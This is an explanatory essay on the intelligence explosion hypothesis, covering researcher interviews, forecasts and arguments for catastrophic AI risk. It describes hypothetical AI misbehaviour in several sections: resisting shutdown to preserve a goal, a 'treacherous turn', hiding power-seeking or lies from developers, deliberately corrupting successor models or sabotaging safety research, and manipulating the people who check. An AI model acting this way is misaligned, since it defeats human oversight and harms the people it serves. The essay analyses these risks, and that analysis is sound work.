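They did not necessarily expect an explosion, which the interviewers defined as AI building better AI, faster and better each time, until capabilities grow exponentially and the process no longer needs people. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the 25 interviews. Because 20 people ranked automated research among the worst risks, at least 11 of them must also have voiced such doubts. The most common reason for concern, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI. A large but temporary speed-up could do that, so the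 group's concern fits the weak version of the hypothesis better than the strong one.

The doubts were mostly about familiar bottlenecks. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would have difficulty telling good ones from bad. The agents in the later experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had this difficulty.

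Researchers at frontier companies and academics differed most over the route to automated AI research. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher objected to the idea that somebody will one day suddenly get self-improvement working.

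The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. One former laboratory researcher said that people inside had watched years of objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers leave universities to join the laboratories, and that laboratories need to impress investors. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much of the disagreement comes from better evidence and how much from selection or incentives. That may become harder to determine, because half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep their best automated AI researchers for internal use.

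The result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, some of them on self-improving or autonomous AI. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from a training programme in AI safety, which also funded the study. The interviewers asked for people who might disagree, but researchers who never think about the subject were unlikely to be included. Field alone sorted the statements into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way.

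One company researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months, and guessed that it might reach 40 hours after another five doublings, in about spring 2027. METR will need longer tasks to test this prediction.

### The paper by 22 authors

A year after those interviews, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should urgently prepare for one. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

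They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition doesn't require machines to reach a particular level or the acceleration to last. Three years of progress in six months, followed by a return to the old pace, would qualify. This is close to the weak version, although it requires faster progress than Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one. The consequences they consider go beyond the definition. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from an AI governance research organisation, mentions that superintelligent systems might arrive rapidly.

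The evidence starts with the laboratories' own figures on automated work. Chan and colleagues add that "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. To project what happens next, they use estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way.

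Where r lies in that range matters a lot. In Jones's equation with no duplicated effort (λ = 1), if software efficiency is doubling every six months when full automation begins, then at r = 1.9 growth becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half, when efficiency has risen about 130-fold. At r = 1.2, the same acceleration takes about four years and a millionfold rise in efficiency, and software might well reach a ceiling before then.

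Chan and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would delay progress. They expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, although AI can learn from its own checked attempts in fields such as coding. They argue that tasks resistant to automation need not prevent an explosion, citing the model by Davidson and colleagues. Hardware also improves in that model, so it only indirectly supports an explosion through software alone, which is the kind their paper is about.

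The main text gives no probability for an explosion. It concludes that the existing evidence is consistent with a coherent pathway to one, but also with a fizzle. The authors accept that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They base their call for urgency on the stakes as well as the likelihood of an explosion. In Axios, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) overstated the paper's claim by reporting that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, where the paper has "could". The article also reported that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

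The paper's 22 signatures are not 22 independent judgements, because some signatories produced parts of the research in question. Davidson and Eth, who both signed, built models that supply much of the case for a software explosion. Davidson and another signatory, the economist Anton Korinek, also co-wrote the model of tasks that resist automation. The paper shows that prominent researchers find this body of work credible enough to put their names to it, but it doesn't test that work.

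Several authors work for companies that profit when people believe AI is about to become far more powerful. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Self-interest does not explain the recommendations well, though, since these include compulsory reporting by AI companies and ways to limit automated research. Hinton has left Google, so his signature is harder to attribute to a commercial motive. However, it was also easy to predict, because he has warned about AI for years.

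### Forecasts with different definitions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more dramatic scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then runs whole research programmes on thousands of chips, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. Field and colleagues described the scenario to interviewees as one in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to superintelligence within the year. This is close to the strong version. But a scenario is not a probability estimate, and each step added to it makes the whole sequence less likely.

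The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and forecasters with good records. It calls the most accurate forecasters "superforecasters". Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption the forecast is later, because the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

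Much of the gap between mid-2028 and 2050 could come from differing definitions. The panel counts a system as general intelligence only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The mid-2028 date covers only AI research projects, which Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate before most other work. Someone could accept both dates, and could also expect general intelligence in 2050 without any feedback loop.

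The panel also answered a question about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, as described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique on an online forum. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probability of that scenario, but corrected the wording after criticism. Its *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality.

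Those are very different claims. One expert might be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance that everybody chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The closest match may also be a poor one. According to the same critique, in an earlier survey by the institute on existential risk, a change in wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

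AI Impacts used a different formulation in 2023. It gave each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question asked how likely this argument was to be about right: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could greatly accelerate technological progress in less than five years. A respondent could accept the argument and still expect people to be doing most research in 2100. The table compares what each source means.

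| Source | What has to happen | Condition or date | Must AI feedback cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | AI capabilities grow exponentially, eventually without human help | None | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of AI progress take months or less | None | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Technological progress becomes much faster in under five years | If AI does nearly all research and development | Yes |
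| *AI 2027* | AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence | During 2027 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | Panellists call it the closest match to reality | In 2030 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, general intelligence | AI outperforms leading professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median date assumes arrival before 2100 | No |

Forecasts for a single year are easier to judge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, checks one set of these predictions against what happened. A good record on such forecasts is a reason to trust someone about next year's AI systems, but a much weaker reason to trust them about an intelligence explosion, because progress with r at 1.2 can look almost the same as progress with r at 0.8 for several years.

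## Which arguments for catastrophic risk need rapid self-improvement

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and it starts from the singularity hypothesis. Only part of the argument needs an intelligence explosion, so doubting that one will happen is not enough reason to conclude that there is little to fear from AI. Fast progress could also lead to disaster without superintelligence or a machine with hostile goals.

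### The argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Thorstad's account of the argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Rapid emergence: self-improving AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within years at most, and perhaps within minutes.
2. Decisive strategic advantage: the project that gets there first gains a lead large enough to dominate the world, and its AI system ends up in control.
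3. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
4. Instrumental convergence: almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent reason to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation, improving itself and acquiring resources.
5. Catastrophe: unless people take effective precautions, the system may well use its power in ways that cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

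The first step is the singularity hypothesis itself, which requires both rapid improvement and very high capability. The second step also requires a gap between the leader and everyone else. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not depend on the hypothesis. They concern how goals relate to intelligence and would apply equally to a system that people took fifty years to build.

The orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have bad goals, not that it probably will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that people wrongly infer the second claim from the first and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Instrumental convergence gives the second claim some support, because it makes many harmless-sounding goals dangerous. For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it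 off. But a defender of the argument must still show that developers are likely to give a system the wrong goals and fail to correct them in time. An intelligence explosion makes timely correction less likely, so the fifth step depends partly on speed, even though the third and fourth don't.

| Step | What it takes from the singularity hypothesis | Strong version | Weak version only | Ordinary progress |
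|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid emergence | Speed and height | Stands | Weakens: the gain is fast but may stop short of superintelligence | Fails, though superintelligence may still arrive slowly |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Speed, height and a gap | Stands if growth keeps accelerating; otherwise depends on the head start | Weakens: the gap may be small or brief | Fails unless something else creates the gap |
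| Orthogonality | Nothing | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Instrumental convergence | Nothing | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Catastrophe | The first two steps, and too little time to correct faults | Stands if bad goals are likely | Weakens: the system may lack the power, and people may have time to respond | Needs a different argument |

Thorstad thinks critics have made too little use of this dependence. Without an intelligence explosion, it is harder to show that one system would dominate the world, or that it would have the extraordinary abilities Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Other arguments for catastrophe don't need an explosion, though Thorstad thinks they have more to prove. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats the danger that advanced AI will seek power in pursuit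 of its goals as a separate argument.

### Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid.

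In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about right and wrong. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon therefore test whether the argument works if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

Müller and Cannon think orthogonality loses its support if both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes hard to explain. Chess programs already have this kind of intelligence at a superhuman level, and they threaten nobody because they can't consider anything beyond the board. In a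 well-known thought experiment, a chess computer works out that it would win more often with more electricity, or with no humans around to interfere. To work that out, it has to consider more than the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then stop short of considering whether winning at chess is worth so much.

They consider two ways to repair the argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting, but that claim would need its own argument. Alternatively, the machine might see what was right and not be moved to do it. The argument would then depend entirely on this lack of motivation and would not need orthogonality.

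In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a paperclip-maximising machine considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more, so the machine keeps that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal.

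On this view, the machine can understand the statement that killing everyone is bad without having to agree with it. If "bad" means "produces fewer paperclips", the statement may be false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept a false statement. If "bad" has some other meaning, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

Häggström's reply works only if the machine has a stable final goal and judges everything by it. He admits some circularity here. When a biologist suggested that the machine might recognise a better goal and switch, he answered that its goal could then never have been paperclips. This answer assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute. He also accepts that the argument would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel bound to act on.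 He doubts this but can't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it. Even such truths might not save humanity, because if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace people with something better at feeling it.

Müller and Cannon show that bad goals are not guaranteed to survive reflection, but the argument for risk requires only a substantial chance that they will. Some people have reflected on their goals at length and still chosen terrible ones. Their objection works better against anyone who takes bad goals for granted. It doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so it applies to generally intelligent systems in all three cases. It is weakest against dangers from narrow abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people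 design or use it badly, even without superintelligence or a singularity.

### From a head start to a decisive lead

An explosion could turn a short head start into a large advantage. If AI capability doubles every two years, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 9% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable.

Even the strong version does not guarantee a decisive lead, because it permits exponential growth, and the ratio between two projects growing exponentially at the same rate stays constant. A project with a one-week head start and a one-month doubling time would remain only about 17% ahead, however long both projects kept growing.

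Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, eventually turns any head start into an enormous lead, as long as growth stays on the hyperbola. Suppose two projects follow the same hyperbola three months apart. The leader is twice as capable as the follower when it is three months from the date at which its curve goes to infinity, four times as capable with one month left, and about ninety times as capable with one day left.

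Under the weak version, the gap between the leader and its rival may close again. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for five months and then levels off at 32 times its starting value, and the rival begins the same growth three months later. The leader is eight times as capable as the rival from the third month to the fifth, but the rival has caught up by the eighth. The outcome depends on what the leader can do in the meantime. If it can disable the rival's computers, the rival may never catch up. If the rival can steal the leader's software, the gap closes sooner.

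Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently within months would have a reason to attack first. This danger requires only that governments believe an explosion is coming, so it could arise even if progress turned out to be ordinary.

A decisive lead could also do great harm without misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers). Chan and colleagues warn that it could severely weaken checks and balances between states and within states and companies. An official or executive could use obedient AI systems to seize power, a risk that doesn't depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

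### Other ways that speed creates danger

The widening margin is one of four dangers that Ord attributes to recursive self-improvement. Another is that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could advance faster than technical safety research, a company's own deliberations, or society's ability to understand what was happening. Chan and colleagues list problems that society might face before it was ready, including pandemics created with the help of AI, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and large-scale disruption of employment. All of these are possible under the weak version, and people could cause them using AI systems that do as they are told.

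Ord also warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. Häggström's paperclip example suggests a motive, since a machine that acts to preserve its goal has a reason to build successors that share it. Automation provides the opportunity, because people may have little or no oversight if AI does most of the work of designing and training its successors, as Chan and colleagues expect could happen in an intelligence explosion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) highlights the risk of self-improvement in systems capable of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

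This danger doesn't require rapid progress. A laboratory that let a misaligned system train its successor would still face it if the training took five years. Rapid progress makes the danger worse by leaving less time to inspect each generation. Ordinary progress offers some protection because people still do most of the research, but that protection shrinks as AI takes over the work.

Ord's remaining concern is that each new model could be a much larger jump from the last. If a laboratory releases a model every three months while AI progresses ten times as fast as before, each release contains two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Society then loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much more powerful ones arrive. Releasing ten intermediate models would restore the smaller steps, but each would be the newest model for only about nine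 days, which is too short to learn much from its failures. At the extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or weeks might make all existing safety measures obsolete.

### Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weak version better supported than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If they are right, refuting the strong version removes only a small part of the reason for concern.

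The dangers Ord describes support the claim about safety, because each can arise from a large gain in a short time. But how large and how fast must the gain be?

Suppose that at the old pace of progress, three years separate the first system in which people can see a dangerous fault from the first in which that fault would be catastrophic. A burst then packs G years of progress into a shorter period by making progress s times as fast. If the whole burst falls within those three years of progress, the time left to respond is

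3 − G(1 − 1/s) years.

| Progress during the burst | Speed-up | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 years |
| 1 year's worth | 10 times | 2.1 years |
| 2 years' worth | 2 times | 2 years |
| 3 years' worth | 2 times | 18 months |
| 3 years' worth | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 3 years' worth | 100 times | 11 days |

A burst that contains one year's progress can shorten the time people have to respond by at most one year, however fast it is. To leave them almost no time, a burst has to cover most of the progress between the warning and the danger. Davidson and Houlden give a 20% chance to an explosion that fits more than ten years of progress into a short period, which would easily cover a three-year gap. With the same gap, one year at the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic would leave people two years to respond.

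Once the burst is large enough, its speed determines which responses are still possible. Suppose that passing a law takes two years and that retraining and testing a model takes three months. With no speed-up, the progress takes three years, which is long enough to pass the law and make twelve attempts at retraining. If progress is twice as fast throughout, the law comes too late, but a laboratory can retrain its model six times. At ten times the old pace it can retrain once, and at a hundred times it can't retrain at all.

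Most of the loss therefore occurs before progress is ten times as fast, well within what the weak version allows. Eleven of the twelve attempts may already be gone under the weak version, and the strong version removes the last one. In this example, institutions fall behind first, when progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

The answer depends heavily on the three-year distance, which is only an assumption. A burst containing three years of progress does much less harm if people get ten years of warning. But if a system hides its faults until it is powerful enough to do catastrophic damage, people get no warning however slow progress is, and the extra time helps only if they use it to get better at finding hidden faults.

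The weak version is less worrying in one important way, because growth may level off before any system is powerful enough to overpower humanity. People could then use the pause to catch up on safety, if the damage so far was reversible. The description "nearly as worrying" therefore seems fair for cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and a seizure of power by people who control AI. It is harder to defend for the machine takeover that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe.

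The weak version could still account for more of the total risk because it is more likely to be true. If someone gives the strong version a 1% chance and the weak version alone a 20% chance, and thinks catastrophe is half as likely under the weak version, then by their estimates the weak version contributes ten times as much risk as the strong one.

### Using the speed-up for safety and defence

The same AI researchers could work on safety. If safety research also became ten times as fast, the 3.6 months in the example would contain three years' worth of it, so a faster pace alone wouldn't leave safety research behind. AI agents have already beaten people at some safety problems with a clear score, including those that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set.

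A leading project could also pause capability research and use its AI systems for safety research. A project three months ahead can pause for three months before its rival catches up, whatever the pace of progress. That pause allows three months of safety research at the old pace, but two and a half years' worth if researchers are ten times as fast. An explosion could therefore make a short lead much more useful to a cautious developer.

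This works only for the parts of safety that AI can speed up. Suppose responding to a fault takes nine months of research, plus three months for people to make decisions, test the fix and install it. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from twelve months to 3.9, slightly more than the 3.6 months available. Even instant research would leave a margin of less than three weeks. Passing laws, expanding vaccine production and getting hospitals to update their computers all take time that faster thinking can't remove.

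Safety research may also be harder to automate than capability research, because its errors are harder to notice. If the AI doing this research is misaligned, it may introduce such errors on purpose.

Defence depends largely on who gets a new ability first. An AI that finds weaknesses in software helps defenders if they can fix the weaknesses before attackers have a comparable system. If both sides get it at the same time, attackers may benefit more, since they need only one unfixed weakness.

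A developer in a close race may feel unable to use any of its lead for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare international agreements that would let everyone slow down without fear of falling behind, along with ways to verify compliance. They and Ord also suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow, and Ord adds enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels. In a September 2023 talk on fast takeoff at Anthropic, Davidson discussed steps that laboratories could take themselves. A limit that applied only to capabilities would leave AI systems free to work on safety and defence at full speed. Chan and colleagues also propose that citizens, civil society and branches of government be able to detect, document and challenge unlawful or harmful uses of AI, and some of this work could help them do so.

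## Arguments for catastrophic risk from ordinary progress

If AI passes human ability without an intelligence explosion, the first step of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is false. Some people who worry about AI no longer rely on that step. Thorstad described two common responses to his paper in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025. Some people retreat to the weak version, which he calls an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. Others have some sympathy with his doubts but say there are better reasons to worry about AI, unrelated to an explosion.

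### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assumes neither an intelligence explosion nor a single dominant system. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and now works at Anthropic, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do. The table gives his premises about what will happen by 2070, his probability for each one if all the earlier ones are true, and the running product of those probabilities.

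| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
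| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic reduction in how well humanity's future could go | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He calls the figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If we assume the first two premises, that APS systems are coming and that companies will want them, his original figures give about 10%.

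The third premise rests on the fact that developers reward behaviour they can observe but don't directly choose the objectives a system ends up with. A system could therefore behave well in tests and still seek power later. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the premise is more likely than not to be false, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. Some writers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems are likely to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, the third and fourth premises need evidence about real systems.

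Carlsmith neither assumes nor excludes an intelligence explosion, so his 5% averages over fast and slow progress and probably overstates the risk from ordinary progress alone. He says people have a better chance of containing the damage when progress is slower. If the probability of the fifth premise were 25% under ordinary progress and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be 3.2%.

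### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two ways of losing control in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought both were more likely than the familiar picture of a single AI system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

One is a slow failure caused by pursuing what people can measure:

1. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not equally better at reaching the goals behind them, such as less crime.
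2. Companies and governments use AI to pursue the measurable goals because it gets results.
3. People notice when a measure and its purpose come apart, and for a time they correct the measure.
4. AI systems become so good at satisfying any measure, including by manipulating the people who check, that human reasoning can no longer steer the outcome.

The other failure ends abruptly:

1. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people will then use it more.
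2. Developers remove the systems they catch seeking influence, which leaves those that hide it better.
3. Society comes to depend on many such systems.
4. A war, a cyberattack or some other shock causes several of them to fail or stop cooperating. The failures spread, and people can't restore control without switching off systems they need.

The collapse in the second case is sudden because the systems depend on one another, not because any of them suddenly becomes more intelligent. It could therefore follow decades of ordinary progress. Slow progress gives people more time to find hidden faults, but also more time to become dependent on the faulty systems.

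Carlsmith describes how training could hide a fault. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The slow failure Christiano describes has a more familiar basis, since organisations already chase targets at the expense of their purpose. But organisations have survived this, and his conclusion holds only if AI gets better at gaming measures than people, with AI's help, are at correcting them.

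### Losing influence because nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't require AI systems to seek power. The argument can be put in five steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
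3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
5. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

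The economic part of the argument starts from the fact that about 60% of US output pays for labour, while consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Shops stock coffee because consumers have money to buy it, and most consumers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

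Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. They also cite Christiano's point that AI labour may become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. It wouldn't be enough for every AI system to do what its designer intended, because the designers would face the same competitive pressure.

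They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people receive all of an economy's income today, and that the economy then grows tenfold while their share falls to 20%. Their income has doubled, but they are relatively disempowered because somebody or something else now directs four-fifths of the economy. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy fourfold, people can buy only half as much of each as before, despite their higher income. Such shortages could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

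Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. People organise when they lose their jobs and influence, and many past trends reversed because people fought them. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

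The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that competition would displace those who held out, but they don't show that this pressure would be stronger than the resistance. A general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs its workers, so resistance has to succeed before AI has replaced most of them. Upheaval also isn't necessarily safer than a quiet decline, since a frightened government might hand more power to AI to keep order.

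Gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it, so there may be no one system to fix. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection has to come later, from managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to slow the process but stress that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

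### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a hundred years' worth of new technology in ten years. Much of their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

1. AI comes to do about as much useful research as all human researchers together.
2. The amount of AI research then keeps growing much faster than the number of human researchers ever could.
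3. Even though ideas get harder to find, technology advances about ten times as fast as before.
4. New weapons, new ways to hold on to power and other hard choices arrive faster than institutions can deal with them.
5. Some of the resulting mistakes are permanent.

For the third step, they use the same kind of equation as Jones. The growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^λ A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. At present S grows by about 4% a year, which in the long run makes A grow by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The two factors together come to about 620, so MacAskill and Moorhouse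 say that a century in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort.

(They also estimate that AI research effort is growing about 600 times as fast as human research effort, at 2,400% a year compared with 4%. That is a separate figure.)

They describe two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Growth over the decade | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
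|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |
| Self-sustaining software feedback | No | Yes |

The conservative scenario exceeds the 600-fold requirement by a factor of more than 16,000, and in their model it produces over three hundred years' worth of technology. Only the aggressive scenario depends on the software loop, which they consider about as likely as not.

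The returns ratio in their equation is 0.75 / 2.4, or about 0.31, so advances in technology as a whole wouldn't be enough to make further progress accelerate. Progress speeds up because AI labour grows rapidly. Even in the conservative scenario, some of that growth depends on AI improving AI. Algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient during a decade in which AI can already do nearly all research, so AI would presumably do much of the work of improving them.

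Without any of those gains, more computing power still produces a thousandfold rise in research effort, which is about enough. But this assumes that the computing power for running AI doubles every year for a decade, even though power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing in this scenario. If it grew by 50% a year instead, it would rise only 58-fold, and algorithms would have to become about ten times as efficient to make up the difference. The argument therefore depends on continued progress in software or a very large supply of new chips, but not on software progress accelerating.

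Physical experiments are a bigger problem. Adding researchers does not make a drug trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics could advance rapidly on their own, and that a vast supply of researchers could plan each experiment much better. They also test a more pessimistic model, in which research depends on the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, barely above the tenfold target, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the conclusion is no longer clear in that case. In the same model, a thousandfold rise would make technology grow only about six times as fast.

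A sixfold acceleration could still be dangerous if decisions took as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

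### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for catastrophic risk without the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they have to explain why one system or group would come to dominate, how AI with less extreme abilities than the hypothesis predicts could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and why anyone should act now. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could use the hypothesis to explain the dominance, the danger and the urgency.

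Carlsmith answers the question about dominance by arguing, correctly, that a catastrophe for humanity doesn't require a single winner. No single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many competing AI systems could likewise leave people without power. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people lose power without anyone seizing it.

But Thorstad also says that slower progress gives people time to learn and react, and the absence of a winner doesn't refute that. Carlsmith expects that people would see warnings, such as weaker systems lying or breaking out of their test environments, but he gives several reasons why these might not be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings because they are better at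 predicting what people will detect. And careless developers may go ahead even if careful ones hold back. He compares this to climate change, a problem that is still growing even though the first calculations date from 1896.

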